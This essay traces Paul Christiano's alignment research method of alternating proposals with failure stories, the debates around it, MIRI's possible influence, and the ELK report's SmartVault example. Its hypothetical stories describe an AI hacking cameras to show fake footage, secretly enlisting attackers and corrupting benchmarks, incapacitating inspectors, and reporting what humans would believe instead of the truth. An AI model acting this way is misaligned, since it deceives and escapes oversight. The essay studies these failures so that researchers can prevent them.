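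Christiano alternates between proposing an algorithm and trying to tell a story in which it produces an AI that is either egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive with an unaligned "benchmark" system. One such story is enough to rule the algorithm out, even if its events are unlikely. If he can't think of a failure, he tries to describe one for the whole class of similar algorithms, or he specifies the algorithm in more detail, since failures are easier to find in a precise proposal. If all his algorithms look doomed, he uses the failures to design a new one. If he can't do that, he adds detail to the failure stories to see whether any of them contradicts itself or something he knows about the world.

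Christiano counted two outcomes as success. One was a precise algorithm for which nobody could tell a failure story, which he thought researchers should then implement and test. The other was a general account of why alignment might be impossible, built from the failures of particular algorithms. He thought such an account would reveal the fundamental difficulties and the extra assumptions about the world that any working method would need. A commenter compared this with advice from Nancy Lynch, a distributed computing theorist. She and her colleagues often alternate between trying to prove that a task is impossible and trying to find an algorithm for it, because someone who works only on the impossibility proof may be trying to prove something false.

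Another commenter pointed out that researchers in programming languages use the same kind of loop. They want to establish a statement of the form

∃x ∀y P(x, y).

For Christiano, x is an alignment proposal, y is a plausible world, and P(x, y) means that x is safe in y. The loop starts with any proposal x and an empty list Y of hard cases. The researcher searches for a world y in which x is unsafe. If there isn't one, x is the answer. Otherwise the researcher adds y to the list, finds a new x that is safe in every world on the list, and searches again. The loop is useful because each step involves only one of the two hard searches, and the list of known cases stays short.

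The loop is guaranteed to give a correct answer only if the search for y is exhaustive. Christiano's loop can stop too early, because it ends when people have looked for a failure and not found one. One reader pointed out that Christiano was asking for a proposal for which nobody can think of a failure, which is a weaker standard than a proposal that has none. Christiano replied that the distinction would not matter until researchers had an algorithm that met even the weaker standard, which felt a long way off.

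### Human feedback and hacked cameras

Christiano's first example is a simple system trained on human ratings. The AI sees the world through cameras and acts through motors. Developers train a generative model to predict what the cameras will show after any series of motor actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate the futures they show, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. In use, the AI searches for a plan whose predicted video would get a high rating.

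The approach could fail if the generative model captures reality better than the people giving the ratings do. Some plans would then gain influence in ways that the model predicts correctly but that people can't see or understand in the video. The AI could use that influence to take over the cameras and show convincing fake footage. Such footage can look much better than any future the AI could actually bring about, so the search would select a plan that secretly gathers resources and produces it.

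Christiano tests such a story by adding detail. For example, developers might want the AI to design a new computing cluster. The AI sets some configuration files in a way that creates a security hole nobody recognizes, and sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The attacker then corrupts the benchmarks that developers use to measure the cluster's performance. Christiano might also specify which search procedure the AI uses, and suppose that developers spend 10% of their budget on human ratings of its current plans. Adding detail could show that the story makes no sense, but here he found nothing that contradicted what he knew. He thought reward hacking of this kind was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain and possibly a long way off, and that was enough for him to reject human feedback as a worst-case solution.

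People can't give an example of a plan they can't understand, so one commenter retold the story with less intelligent overseers. Very dumb goblins build an AI as smart as an average human and reward it for the assembled furniture they see in its predicted videos. The AI learns to turn off its cameras, drag in furniture from the office next door, and turn the cameras back on. The goblins conclude that the AI creates furniture by magic. They keep replacing the pieces that disappear from the office, which lets the AI continue.

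### Amplification and inaccessible information

An obvious fix is to give the human raters AI assistants that point out consequences they would otherwise miss. Amplification is one way to do this. Another is debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In an earlier post, *Inaccessible information*, Christiano had tried to describe how this whole family of methods could fail.

In his story, an AI learns to model the world from a large number of videos. Gradient descent searches through many possible physical models and selects a good one, which might be a complicated mix of low-level physics and higher-level abstractions. The model predicts both what cameras will show and what happens off screen, such as what code is running on someone's computer. These predictions are economically useful and have no close substitute.

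Finding the model took far more computation than the trained AI can do when it answers a question. The search also produced intermediate results that would justify the final choice, such as statistics summarizing each half of the data. These results are too large for the AI to memorize and would take too much computation to reproduce. So there is no apparent way to split the work of finding the model into pieces and hand them to assistants or debaters.

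That leaves developers with two bad options. If they distrust the model and refuse to use it, their system is not economically competitive. If they use it, the AI may again find a plan in which computers outside the cameras' view take over the cameras and make them show a false scene. The overseers can't tell that this plan is bad, because amplification gives them no access to the off-screen information.

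Shah thought this was a clearer and more general version of an old objection. Years earlier, people had asked how amplification could translate between two languages if the humans involved knew only one of them. As an example of the danger, he described an AI that learns a language only from a large body of text and then seeks power whenever it is working in that language. The amplified overseer may not be able to detect this.

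Christiano remembered discussing the translation example at a workshop in about 2016. At the time he thought the amplified group might do the learning itself, inside its tree of questions and answers. He later came to think amplification could at best provide an "enlightened prior", meaning well-considered starting beliefs that something else must then update on the evidence. He still did not think it was very obvious that the original approach was impossible, or that anyone had written a very clean argument against it.

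This story fills a gap in his 2018 answer to critics, in which he conceded that an amplified group would need to relearn some human skills from data. If he is right about inaccessible information, the group may be unable to relearn them in small pieces. The story doesn't prove this, since it assumes that no clever shortcut exists, but his method requires only that the assumption be plausible.

### Imitative generalization and the low-level physics model

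Imitative generalization was Christiano's attempt to deal with inaccessible information by changing what the training process searches for. Gradient descent normally searches for any model that predicts the data, whether or not people can understand it. Imitative generalization searches only among models that a human can understand, perhaps with help from aligned assistants. The goal is to find one that the human finds plausible and can use to predict the data successfully, down to the next pixel of a video. Someone who understood the world well enough to make such predictions might also be able to tell whether the cameras had been hacked.

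The idea is vague enough to cover a whole family of algorithms, which differ in how they represent the models, how they search, and how they judge plausibility in advance. One simple way to score a model z is

score(z) = log prior(z) + log P(data | z).

The prior is how plausible z seems before anyone looks at the data, and P(data | z) is the probability a human using z would assign to the data.

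In Christiano's failure story, an AI models the world in terms of atoms and predicts human behaviour by simulating the atoms that people are made of. The training data happens to be easy to read directly off the simulation, perhaps by finding the atoms in the computer that stores the data. The AI learns this trick and nothing else about how atoms relate to larger things.

Suppose that z contains the low-level facts and the trick for reading off the data, and that f is a set of further facts about which atoms make up people, cameras and other things humans care about. Adding f to z does not improve the predictions, because z already predicts the video. But z and f together are less likely to be true than z alone, so

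prior(z + f) < prior(z), while P(data | z + f) = P(data | z).

Adding f lowers the score, so the search leaves f out. The human can then predict every pixel without knowing whether the camera is being hacked.

A reader asked why the humans wouldn't notice that they could not predict anything they cared about, and have the AI search again. In a case this extreme they probably would notice. But rejecting z does not direct the search toward the right f. The search cannot use the video to distinguish true high-level facts from false ones that sound equally plausible, so the humans would need another way to check them.

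Christiano then found that his story was inconsistent. The computer running the simulation is part of the world it simulates, so it would have to simulate itself in full detail along with everything else, which is impossible. A careful critic might have stopped there and concluded that imitative generalization was safe from the objection.

The objection also applies to an AI that does not model the world in terms of atoms. A realistic AI has to reason about some parts of the world heuristically and at a high level, but its model could still be lower-level than the ones people are used to. More realistically, its concepts might be simpler than human ones but alien. Adding facts that connect those concepts to human ones would still lower the prior without improving the predictions. After more thought, Christiano concluded that something like this could probably happen, and he went back to improving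 or replacing imitative generalization. The difficulty of connecting an AI's concepts to human ones became central to ARC's December 2021 report. The report also turned his practice of alternately making proposals and finding how they fail into a formal game between a "builder" and a "breaker".

### What makes a story plausible

The method depends on which stories count as plausible, and Christiano treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He expects stories to feel stranger as they become more concrete, and accepts this until they contradict some clear assumption about reality that an alignment method might rely on. He then wants to state that assumption explicitly. One of his examples is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with aligned AI can match whatever strategies an unaligned AI would use to gain influence.

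Shah liked the general approach but could not see how to apply this bar, because one simple story seemed to rule out every algorithm. Developers use an algorithm to train a model for some task, but they fail to consider some circumstance C. The model learns a heuristic that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in C, and then C happens. Even amplified humans can't consider everything, so it is always possible to tell this story.

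Christiano said that this is basically where he starts. He then asks what about H and C would lead the model to kill people. He tries to describe a model that behaves well in training and disastrously elsewhere, then looks for another that would do better in training or be easier to learn. If he finds one, the original story is probably wrong about what training would produce. Otherwise he adds more detail to the story, but only a limited number of times, because nobody could fill in a billion parameters one by one.

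Christiano agreed that this involves discretion. Shah replied that he did not think he could replicate Christiano's intuitions and so did not feel able to use the method himself, though he meant this as a comment on his own abilities, not on the method's merits. The reliance on intuition is still a serious limitation, because two careful researchers could disagree about whether the same algorithm passes and have no agreed way to settle the matter.

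Another commenter, Ofer, offered a story that would defeat any competitive scheme that relies on helper models. A helper has to be capable enough to make other models safe or evaluate their safety, but simple enough that it is either unlikely to be egregiously misaligned or its misalignment is easy to detect without another helper. Perhaps no model meets both conditions. Ofer compared this to the evolutionary path from the first mammal to humans, which does not seem to include any creature that would meet both. Evolution was not selecting for such a creature, but Ofer noted that nobody knows how to make a competitive training process select for such a model either.

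Ben Pace, who called *My research methodology* his favourite of Christiano's posts, had a related doubt. He thought the move from human feedback to AI assistants might already assume an answer to how to align the assistants. These objections apply to amplification and to versions of imitative generalization that use assistants. Ofer's story is still abstract, since it does not describe a particular helper or explain why the helper turns against people. But by his own rule, Christiano would have to show that the story is implausible.

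Christiano also expected the opposite complaint, that his stories are too unrealistic to be useful. He agreed that neural networks would not in practice learn to "simulate physics at a low level" or deduce everything from a fixed list of axioms. But he expected powerful models to take steps that resemble logical deduction and physical modelling, and he doubted that a method that fails for simple kinds of thinking would work for complicated ones. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have some part people can easily understand, but less likely to consist only of such parts. He was willing to reject a story if its model was too weak, for example if it could not speak natural language or roughly understand what people want.

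One commenter wanted researchers to add assumptions much more freely. They had designed an agent with three safety interlocks and would assume it was very unlikely to predict that the interlocks would survive an action that would destroy them. Simulations and real experiments could make this assumption more credible. This is a reasonable way to reduce risk, but it conflicts with Christiano's standard. He rejects algorithms over failures he considers possible but uncertain, so a low probability alone would not make a failure acceptable.

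### The estimate and the role of experiments

Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which researchers can't come up with a plausible story of egregious misalignment. He was not estimating the chance that such a strategy would be safe. He thought that if the search failed, it would probably still turn up some simple "hard cases" in which egregious misalignment feels inevitable.

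Christiano defended the upper figure of 50% against the objection that his estimate was far too optimistic. He based it largely on intuitions and thought it would be crazy to be confident on that basis. Part of his optimism came from his own progress. Ten years earlier he had felt kind of hopeless about the problem, but he had since come to think that people could evaluate an AI's actions instead of their outcomes, and could use AI assistants to judge better than they could alone. He also thought imitative generalization was a plausible way to address the big remaining limitation of amplification.

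He also compared worst-case alignment to problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where researchers often find either a solution or a clear reason why there isn't one. He considered exceptions surprisingly rare. One is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

The comparison is weaker than Christiano would like because the alignment problem is so imprecisely stated. A theorist can write down the exact graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, but nobody can fully specify a story about the world. Christiano acknowledged this and pointed to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret and only gradually turned them into formal definitions. He hoped that alignment researchers were also approaching some precise problem, though he called feasibility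 one of his biggest concerns about the method.

Christiano did not expect "to literally have a proof-of-safety". At best, he expected convincing arguments and some years of trying and failing to find a plausible failure story. Experiments might still reveal failures that nobody had anticipated. They would also be needed to measure what theory can't determine, such as whether an aligned system costs 1.01 times as much to train as an unaligned one or 101 times as much.

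Christiano thought that applied work would eventually take orders of magnitude more resources than theory, even if theorists found a really good algorithm. He thought there was a roughly even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter. He therefore wanted researchers to do theoretical and empirical work at the same time, and described pen-and-paper work as a fast first step.

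### Five levels of caution

A commenter on *My research methodology* asked how its standard compared with others, including security mindset. They proposed a scale based on what it would take to satisfy the people developing a scheme:

1. Naive alignment. The developers are satisfied once they can tell a story about how the scheme works. The commenter expected this at many AI labs.

2. Typical-case alignment. They have tried hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure does not seem to be the most likely outcome. The commenter expected this at better labs with big, well-respected safety teams.

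3. Worst-case alignment. They have tried hard to think of failures and can't come up with a plausible one. The commenter placed Christiano's method here.

4. Ordinary paranoia. They can't come up with any failure that is even logically and physically possible.

5. Security mindset. They also have a written argument that the scheme won't fail, with premises that are concrete, highly likely to be true, and free of value-laden concepts such as "safe". The commenter believed this was what MIRI advocates and saw shades of it in Christiano's method.

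On this scale, Christiano's method demands less than ordinary paranoia, which Yudkowsky had already considered inadequate. How much less depends on what counts as plausible. The commenter noted that the method approaches ordinary paranoia if "plausible" is defined loosely, and typical-case alignment if it is defined strictly.

Christiano did not think worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia were very different, and saw no need for a firm line between them. The most plausible failure he could think of might become less plausible over time, until it was obviously completely implausible. He described security mindset as "a qualitatively further-off stopping point" rather than a different methodology. After researchers have looked for a failure story for a while without finding one, they can ask why such stories seem impossible and try to argue that none can exist. But the further they go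 in this direction, the more he expected empirical research to replace theory.

Christiano and Yudkowsky both value an argument for safety that does not depend on listing attacks, but they differ about when researchers need one. In Yudkowsky's dialogues, the designer starts from such an argument. Christiano might write it at the end, and he would start implementing an algorithm once the algorithm was precise and he could no longer tell a failure story about it.

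Christiano's approach differs from the patching that Yudkowsky criticized, although each new algorithm in his three examples responds to the failure of the last. He tries to defeat whole classes of algorithms at once, and he replaces the training method instead of adding another defence to it. He also hoped to find a very simple algorithm, since much of modern machine learning uses simple algorithms that look good in theory and scale well in practice. A simple algorithm would make it easier to write a short argument for safety, but the method guarantees neither the algorithm nor the argument.

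### Whether egregious misalignment is strange

The first version of the post called egregious misalignment "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". But one commenter found it natural and expected, perhaps because of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reason to seek power and avoid correction.

Yudkowsky called the phrase a bizarre way to describe something that he and Christiano agreed was the default result of optimizing for almost anything, such as paperclips. He worried that newcomers might conclude from it that a giant model trained to produce outputs people rate highly is safe unless somebody adds special code to make it dangerous. He suspected that Christiano was tacitly assuming exotic safety techniques that did not exist. Careless programming often causes buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the memory set aside for some data,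 but programmers know how to prevent them. Yudkowsky's point was that nobody could yet show in detail what code would prevent egregious misalignment.

Christiano still felt fine about the phrase, but he changed the sentence because two people had found it confusing. He explained the phrase with another software example, in which unzipping a malicious file makes a computer record every keystroke and send the record to a remote server. In some sense this is the default unless programmers take extensive precautions. But it is so different from what anyone wants an unzipping program to do that correctly written code should prevent it, regardless of how compression works. He did not claim that such failures are easy to avoid, but he rejected the inference that "the default result of optimizing for almost anything" must also be the default result of people trying to build useful AI without exotic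 technology.

Another commenter made a similar distinction with bridges. Most possible bridge designs would fall down immediately, but real bridges almost never do, because engineers don't pick designs at random. Likewise, the commenter argued, even if most possible AI designs with large-scale goals would be dangerous, it doesn't follow that developers are likely to build one of them. Someone answered that this argument relies on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that stands up, and nobody could yet do the equivalent for AI. In a further reply, a commenter asked whether bridges hadn't often collapsed for thousands of years, before builders had exact models and experience of many designs.

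Christiano did not think bridges captured his own intuition. If asked whether it should be possible to design a bridge that stands even in the worst case, he would first ask why that would be possible. But if he wrote some code and it started searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he would feel that he had made an avoidable mistake. The first commenter found this trivial, since pulling the pin on a grenade and sitting on it is also an avoidable mistake. Christiano replied that he only wanted to claim that the mistake was avoidable. Because his intuition did not seem to depend on empirical facts, he found it plausible that whether alignment can be solved did not depend on them either.

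This intuition explains why he thought a worst-case solution was worth looking for, but it is weak evidence that one exists. Programmers can expect to write a safe unzipping program because they already know a lot about writing secure code. Yudkowsky complained that AI developers have no comparable knowledge.

Christiano guessed that his greater optimism about exotic alignment techniques removed perhaps 25–50% of the total alignment risk. More of their disagreement about the overall danger came from his view that, if nobody found a solution, "winging it" was much more likely to work long enough for early AI systems to change the situation completely. So he was looking for a method that would work in the worst case, though he didn't expect the worst case to happen.

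### Wei Dai's question about security proofs

Wei Dai asked Christiano why his comparison with cryptography had not made him much more pessimistic about alignment, as it had Dai. In cryptography, a security proof shows that certain kinds of attack can't succeed if certain assumptions hold. Dai asked whether Christiano would want similar "alignment proofs" before letting an algorithm become potentially superintelligent. He also asked what Christiano would do if such proofs weren't feasible, or if nobody could be very confident in the proofs' definitions and assumptions.

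On the first question, Christiano said he was not sure, and thought he might become more pessimistic if he worked through concrete cases in which people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. But in his experience, theorists could usually describe a hypothetical way to break a practical system, and the real trouble was that people normally don't care much about security. Although he was a layperson in the field, he expected that for almost any practical system with a supposed security proof, he could quickly describe possible attacks that the proof did not rule out.

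He suggested testing this on SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Its security proof might have no material weakness, or one that experts already knew about. If it had an unknown weakness, finding it might take an interested layperson moderate effort, or an expert significant effort. Christiano guessed that people already knew of a weakness, and that if they didn't, a layperson could find one.

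The answer matters for Christiano's method, which relies on people being able to think of the important failures. If experts often miss gaps in security proofs, an alignment algorithm could survive years of scrutiny and still have a fatal flaw, but gaps that are mostly obvious to anyone who looks give little reason to doubt a long and serious search for failure stories. Christiano had only skimmed the paper on SSH, so his guess does little to settle this. He also found the analogy less convincing than Dai did, because alignment seemed to him more about avoiding creating an adversary.

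Christiano wanted a lot of work done before anyone deployed an algorithm whose failure would be catastrophic. Ideally, researchers would prove what key properties they could and show how the system might fail if their main claims were wrong. They would test it on inputs designed to make it misbehave. They would also change the training procedure in the worst ways their arguments for alignment allowed, then evaluate the resulting system extensively.

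Christiano had less to say about what to do if confidence remained low. He was not sure exactly what Dai was asking, and expected that researchers would do what they could in every area. He asked whether Dai wanted to know when Christiano would start using his political capital to delay deployment, but named no conditions for doing so.

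## What the record shows about MIRI's influence

By 2021 Christiano was holding every alignment method to a standard close to the one MIRI had applied to his. MIRI's criticism may have caused this change or been one of several influences, or Christiano may have reached a similar standard on his own. There is fairly good evidence that MIRI influenced which problems he worked on, but much less that his standard for a solution came from MIRI.

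### Christiano's own chronology

In the comments on *My research methodology*, Shah asked Christiano what finally made an old objection to amplification convincing enough for him to start work on a different algorithm. Christiano doubted there had ever been a time when nobody could tell a story in which amplification fails, and he did not identify a single turning point. His optimism may have peaked while he was writing a post about ALBA, an early version of the scheme, but by the time he finished the post he basically had a failure story for it. He also saw no clear distinction between making big changes to amplification and replacing it.

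Until mid-2017, Christiano still thought something like amplification might work without many big changes. By early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental ingredients, and he began discussing this with colleagues at OpenAI, mostly Geoffrey Irving. Christiano thinks Irving was never as worried as he was, partly because Irving had the more typical aim of finding something that worked well enough in practice, while Christiano focused on the worst case.

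Christiano gave two reasons for not seeing the problems sooner. He moved into applied work in 2016, and his views then changed more slowly. He also had only a vague idea of informed oversight and had not worked out which parts of it were hard or necessary. He had to go through many examples before he felt confident. One was implicit extortion, in which someone gets a learning system to comply by penalizing it whenever it doesn't, without making a threat. He thought another problem, with very large trees of questions, should have been obvious in advance, but amplification had too many parts that might be broken for him to give each one enough attention.

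The dates of Christiano's posts don't reliably show when he changed his mind. Dai asked why he had written in *Inaccessible information* that he was not becoming more pessimistic about amplification, only a month before he published the idea behind imitative generalization. Christiano answered that he meant it mainly as a clarification, and that it covered the same kinds of hard cases as a post he had written a year and a half earlier. He described his recent posts in general as largely catching up in public. He set out his method in March 2021, but his doubts about amplification were at least three years older.

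His move from OpenAI to ARC is no better as a marker. He told Shah that his reason for going back to theory was "definitely not" that he now believed the algorithms weren't ready. He had stopped doing theory to help get applied work going, and returned to it for a variety of reasons. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session he held on 30 April and 1 May 2021, Christiano said he left OpenAI largely because he wanted to do more conceptual work, which he had generally expected to return to. He would probably have left sooner, but Irving's departure left him managing the alignment team. Many of the people he talked with there had also left, which gave him less reason to stay. He mentioned no criticism from MIRI or anyone else.

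On dates alone, MIRI is still a plausible cause. Christiano was optimistic until mid-2017, Yudkowsky published his security dialogues that November, and by early 2018 Christiano had serious doubts. That last date is too vague to show whether the doubts came before or after Yudkowsky's written objections of 16 March. But Yudkowsky wrote those after several conversations with Christiano, so his criticism could have influenced Christiano before he published it.

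The workshop of about 2016 counts against this story. Christiano discussed the example of translating between languages there, so he knew an early form of the objection in *Inaccessible information* well before Yudkowsky published his dialogues or objections. He did not yet think it was fatal, and he doesn't say who raised it or whether anyone from MIRI was there.

### The problems he worked on

Christiano credited people at MIRI with changing his mind on at least one technical question, how much extra information it takes to get an honest predictor. This is the clearest evidence of influence because he says both what he came to believe and who convinced him. But the question concerns a method he had already stopped favouring, and it differs from the problem that led him to imitative generalization.

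Christiano's other apparent credits to Yudkowsky are more ambiguous. He called Yudkowsky's 2018 objections legitimate, but he listed many of the same obstacles himself that month. While still developing amplification, he wrote in another discussion that Yudkowsky had long understood that idealized predictors have reliability problems much like those of machine learning. He was arguing that MIRI's approach would run into the same problems as his own, and that researchers should therefore focus on the difficulties the two approaches shared. He did not say he had learned about these reliability problems from Yudkowsky.

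By 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano were making similar arguments about the danger. Yudkowsky worried about misleading newcomers, and Christiano replied that he spent much of his time telling people in machine learning to be more scared. He said his arguments were mostly weaker forms of Yudkowsky's, and those people did not believe even the weaker forms.

During the question-and-answer session, Christiano considered which safety research would help if AI suddenly reached a risky level. His examples included the arguments about risk and "deceptive alignment" that came from MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the wider rationalist community. Deceptive alignment usually means that a model behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. He expected these arguments to help developers notice warning signs and pause. He therefore gave a community that included MIRI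 some credit for drawing attention to the kind of failure his own method was meant to rule out.

He also suggested that the arguments about learned optimizers might be the most important thing alignment researchers had learned in ten years. According to these arguments, machine learning will probably produce a system that is trying to do something, and the system can do well in training no matter what it is trying to do. He and Yudkowsky had discussed a similar idea, unwanted goal-seeking processes, in 2018, but he did not say who had thought of it first.

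MIRI's mathematics had a smaller effect. Christiano sometimes found it useful for examples when thinking about reasoners, especially logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. But he would have much preferred work that went more directly "for the throat", and had told Yudkowsky much the same three years before. MIRI had also studied ontology identification, the problem of matching an AI's concepts to human ones, before ARC took it up.

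Christiano's own research gave him problems too. When asked what had changed in his thinking over the previous few months, he mentioned many detailed theoretical points. Perhaps the most interesting was that models that tell people what they want to hear account for more of the long-term difficulty than he had imagined.

MIRI probably contributed to Christiano's picture of what could go wrong. It is harder to tell how much, because he was also finding many of the same problems through his own work and conversations with people elsewhere.

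### The standard of success

*My research methodology* does not mention MIRI or security mindset. Christiano explained how his method relates to them only after a commenter brought up both. He thanks Ajeya Cotra, Nick Beckstead and Jared Kaplan, none of whom worked at MIRI, for comments on a draft. This is weak evidence against MIRI's influence, since he was explaining a method and had no particular reason to trace its history.

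He does compare his method with theoretical computer science. In the post, he describes a theorist who wonders how an algorithm will cope with a graph made of two densely connected clusters with only two edges between them. The theorist tells a story about how the algorithm fails in that case, then tries to fix the algorithm. Similarly, researchers working on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, used intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they had formal definitions. Christiano had trained mostly as a theorist as an undergraduate and began learning about machine learning in graduate school, so he would have known this way of working without MIRI's help.

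The two standards may also be similar because they have related sources. Yudkowsky took his from computer security, and Christiano compares his with the early days of cryptography. People in both fields expect an adversary to look for whatever case the designer missed. Two people who started from that expectation could plausibly have reached similar standards without either persuading the other.

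One of Christiano's recollections suggests that part of the method is older than amplification. Between 2012 and 2014 he dismissed imitation learning and basically gave up on machine learning as a route to alignment. He recognized the mistake only when he tried to write up more carefully why those approaches were doomed. Working out in detail how an approach would fail is a routine step in the 2021 method. But this is a single episode, recalled years later, and it doesn't show that he already rejected any method with a plausible failure story.

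The method shows more clearly in March 2018, in the prize Christiano offered for criticism and in his concern with reliability. He was already looking for worst cases when Yudkowsky's objections appeared, though he had heard some of those objections in person.

Techniques such as adversarial training deal with the worst input a trained model might encounter. In 2021 Christiano instead wanted an algorithm that would work under the worst plausible facts about what neural networks learn and how they generalize. An algorithm can fail this test even if every model trained with it so far behaves well. His disagreement with Irving is the best clue to when he made this step. If he remembered it correctly, he already had something like the 2021 standard in 2018, when amplification was still his main public proposal.

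Christiano's reasons for wanting a strict standard also differed from MIRI's. In his interview with Filan, he guessed that AI would take between one and five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human labour basically obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of this taking only about a month. In the question-and-answer session, he said he mostly agreed with the economist Robin Hanson rather than Yudkowsky in their debate about sudden AI takeoff. He found Yudkowsky's AI-specific arguments "mostly kind of weak".

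A very fast takeoff would be a strong reason to get alignment right in advance, but Christiano put more weight on the advantages for research. He also still required aligned AI to be competitive. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* summarizes him as caring more about this than MIRI, which was more willing to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities. If he had simply adopted MIRI's standard, one might expect him to have accepted more of MIRI's reasons for it.

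Christiano also did not seem to get his optimism from the people around him. He gave about even odds that someone could develop an algorithm that looks on paper as if it should just work for powerful systems, and he considered this his biggest disagreement with his own community. He said most of them did not expect it to happen but were excited for him to try.

The main reason to doubt that Christiano worked independently is that he knew MIRI's views so well that he may have absorbed parts of them without noticing. When a reader asked how well he could state Yudkowsky's view of the alignment problem in terms Yudkowsky would accept, Christiano thought he would be close to the favourite in a contest with anyone outside MIRI, although Yudkowsky's positions still surprised him at times.

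In *My research methodology*, Christiano described much of his progress as "a personal journey of rediscovering things that other people already knew", but he didn't say who those people were. He may have reached the same conclusions independently, or he may have heard an objection years earlier and only later understood its force. He might not be able to tell which.

MIRI's criticism therefore probably did not cause the change by itself, because much of what Christiano needed was already available to him, including the language objection in about 2016 and the habits of theoretical computer science before that. MIRI may still have made him stricter, or made him take some failures seriously sooner. The evidence fits that about as well as it fits the view that he reached his standard alone.

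### What evidence would settle the question

Published writing probably understates MIRI's influence. Christiano said he kept up with research mostly by word of mouth, and that talking with other researchers one to one was far more valuable than broadcasting ideas. He also thought that people at MIRI had many ideas they had not really written up, such as their reasons for expecting machine learning to produce goal-directed behaviour, especially in situations unlike its training. Any such ideas that reached him in conversation may not appear in the published record.

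One reader asked Christiano who the best critic of his alignment research was and what that critic had been right about. Another asked where he got valuable insights, apart from his own research. No reply appears under either question.

A direct answer would help, but documents from the time would be better evidence than another recollection. If notes from before his conversations with Yudkowsky showed him rejecting an alignment method because of something that might be true of neural networks, that would strongly suggest he reached the standard independently. If he first adopted it in a letter replying to an objection from MIRI, the case that MIRI played a causal role would be much stronger. Notes from the 2016 workshop could show who raised the language problem. His 2018 messages to Irving could show whether he was already insisting on the worst case, and whether he justified this by citing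 MIRI, theoretical computer science or his own failed attempts.

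## The ELK report of December 2021

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), ARC's first technical report, addresses the difficulty that had held back imitative generalization. A model may predict every pixel of a video and still give people no way to learn whether someone has hacked the camera. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the report's name for the problem of training such a model to tell people what it knows about events off screen. The knowledge is "latent" because the model uses it to make predictions but doesn't include it in its output.

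### The SmartVault

The report's example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't operate all the actuators, so an AI operates them. The AI has much the same design as the one with hacked cameras in *My research methodology*. Its predictor takes the first part of a video and a possible series of actions, and forecasts the rest of the video. The AI then carries out a series of actions whose forecast video people would rate highly.

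Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and people would rate it highly because the forecast video still shows a diamond. The owner could install more cameras or send someone to look, but a capable enough AI might get around those checks too. Christiano and colleagues worried most about a case in which the AI incapacitates the inspectors and writes their report itself. They also disliked having to add more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

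"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposed using the predictor's knowledge instead. If the predictor correctly forecasts what a hacked camera will show, something in its computation must reflect the hacking. Developers could add a reporter that reads this internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. If the reporter answered that the diamond would no longer be on its pedestal, people could reject the plan without understanding how it worked.

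The obvious way to train the reporter is on questions people can answer confidently. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that people would notice any tampering it attempts. Developers would then hope that the reporter also answers honestly when a stronger AI is in charge. The researchers found this hope plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to understand the situation and the reporter might only need to describe what the predictor understands.

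### Two reporters with the same training loss

To look for a way this could fail, they supposed that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend directly on others. The net gives the probability of each value of a variable, given the values of the variables that point to it. Some variables might be high-level, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and others low-level, such as the voltage on a wire.

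Let v₁ be the first part of the video, a the actions, v₂ the rest of the video, and z all the other variables. The predictor fixes v₁ and a, computes

P(z, v₂ | v₁, a),

and outputs its probabilities for v₂. People reason with a Bayes net of their own, whose variables are h. To label a training case they watch the whole video, infer P_H(h | v₁, a, v₂), and answer the question from the relevant parts of h.

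The reporter that developers want is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's variables into human ones:

h = f(z).

For instance, the predictor might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space, while people have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the point that contains the diamond and checks which of these values fits.

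The reporter that developers don't want is the human simulator. It uses only the video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe:

P_H(h | v₁, a, v₂).

People understand everything that happens in the training cases, so both reporters answer every question correctly and have the same training loss. They differ only when a stronger AI tampers in a way people can't detect. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. The training data doesn't determine which of the two gradient descent will find.

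This tie depends on perfect labels. Suppose labellers get 1% of 10,000 training cases wrong, and anyone who saw the same videos would make the same mistakes. The human simulator reproduces those mistakes, so it matches all 10,000 labels. The direct translator is right about the diamond every time and therefore misses 100 labels, so training favours the human simulator. Random slips, such as pressing the wrong button, would not have this effect, since neither reporter could predict them.

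Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside. They thought developers could penalize only answers that people are confident are wrong, train AI critics to point out possible mistakes, and recheck the few cases that affect the reporter most. If 10,000 cases are enough to train the direct translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable, but if training takes a billion cases, the rate must be about one in a billion. Even perfect labels would only restore the tie, and they thought breaking it was the more fundamental problem.

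They acknowledged that a real neural network would reason much more messily than a Bayes net. But they thought it would probably use something similar for some of its reasoning, and that the mess would, if anything, make honest reporting harder. They had also tried several other simple models of how a predictor might think, and found similar failures in all of them.

### The rules of the game

The report presents Christiano's method as a game between a builder and a breaker:

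1. The builder proposes a training strategy.

2. The breaker describes a test case in which it might fail, such as a predictor and a human who use different Bayes nets.

3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that case.

4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead.

5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. The builder may ask for more detail, look for contradictions, or argue that training would produce the good reporter after all.

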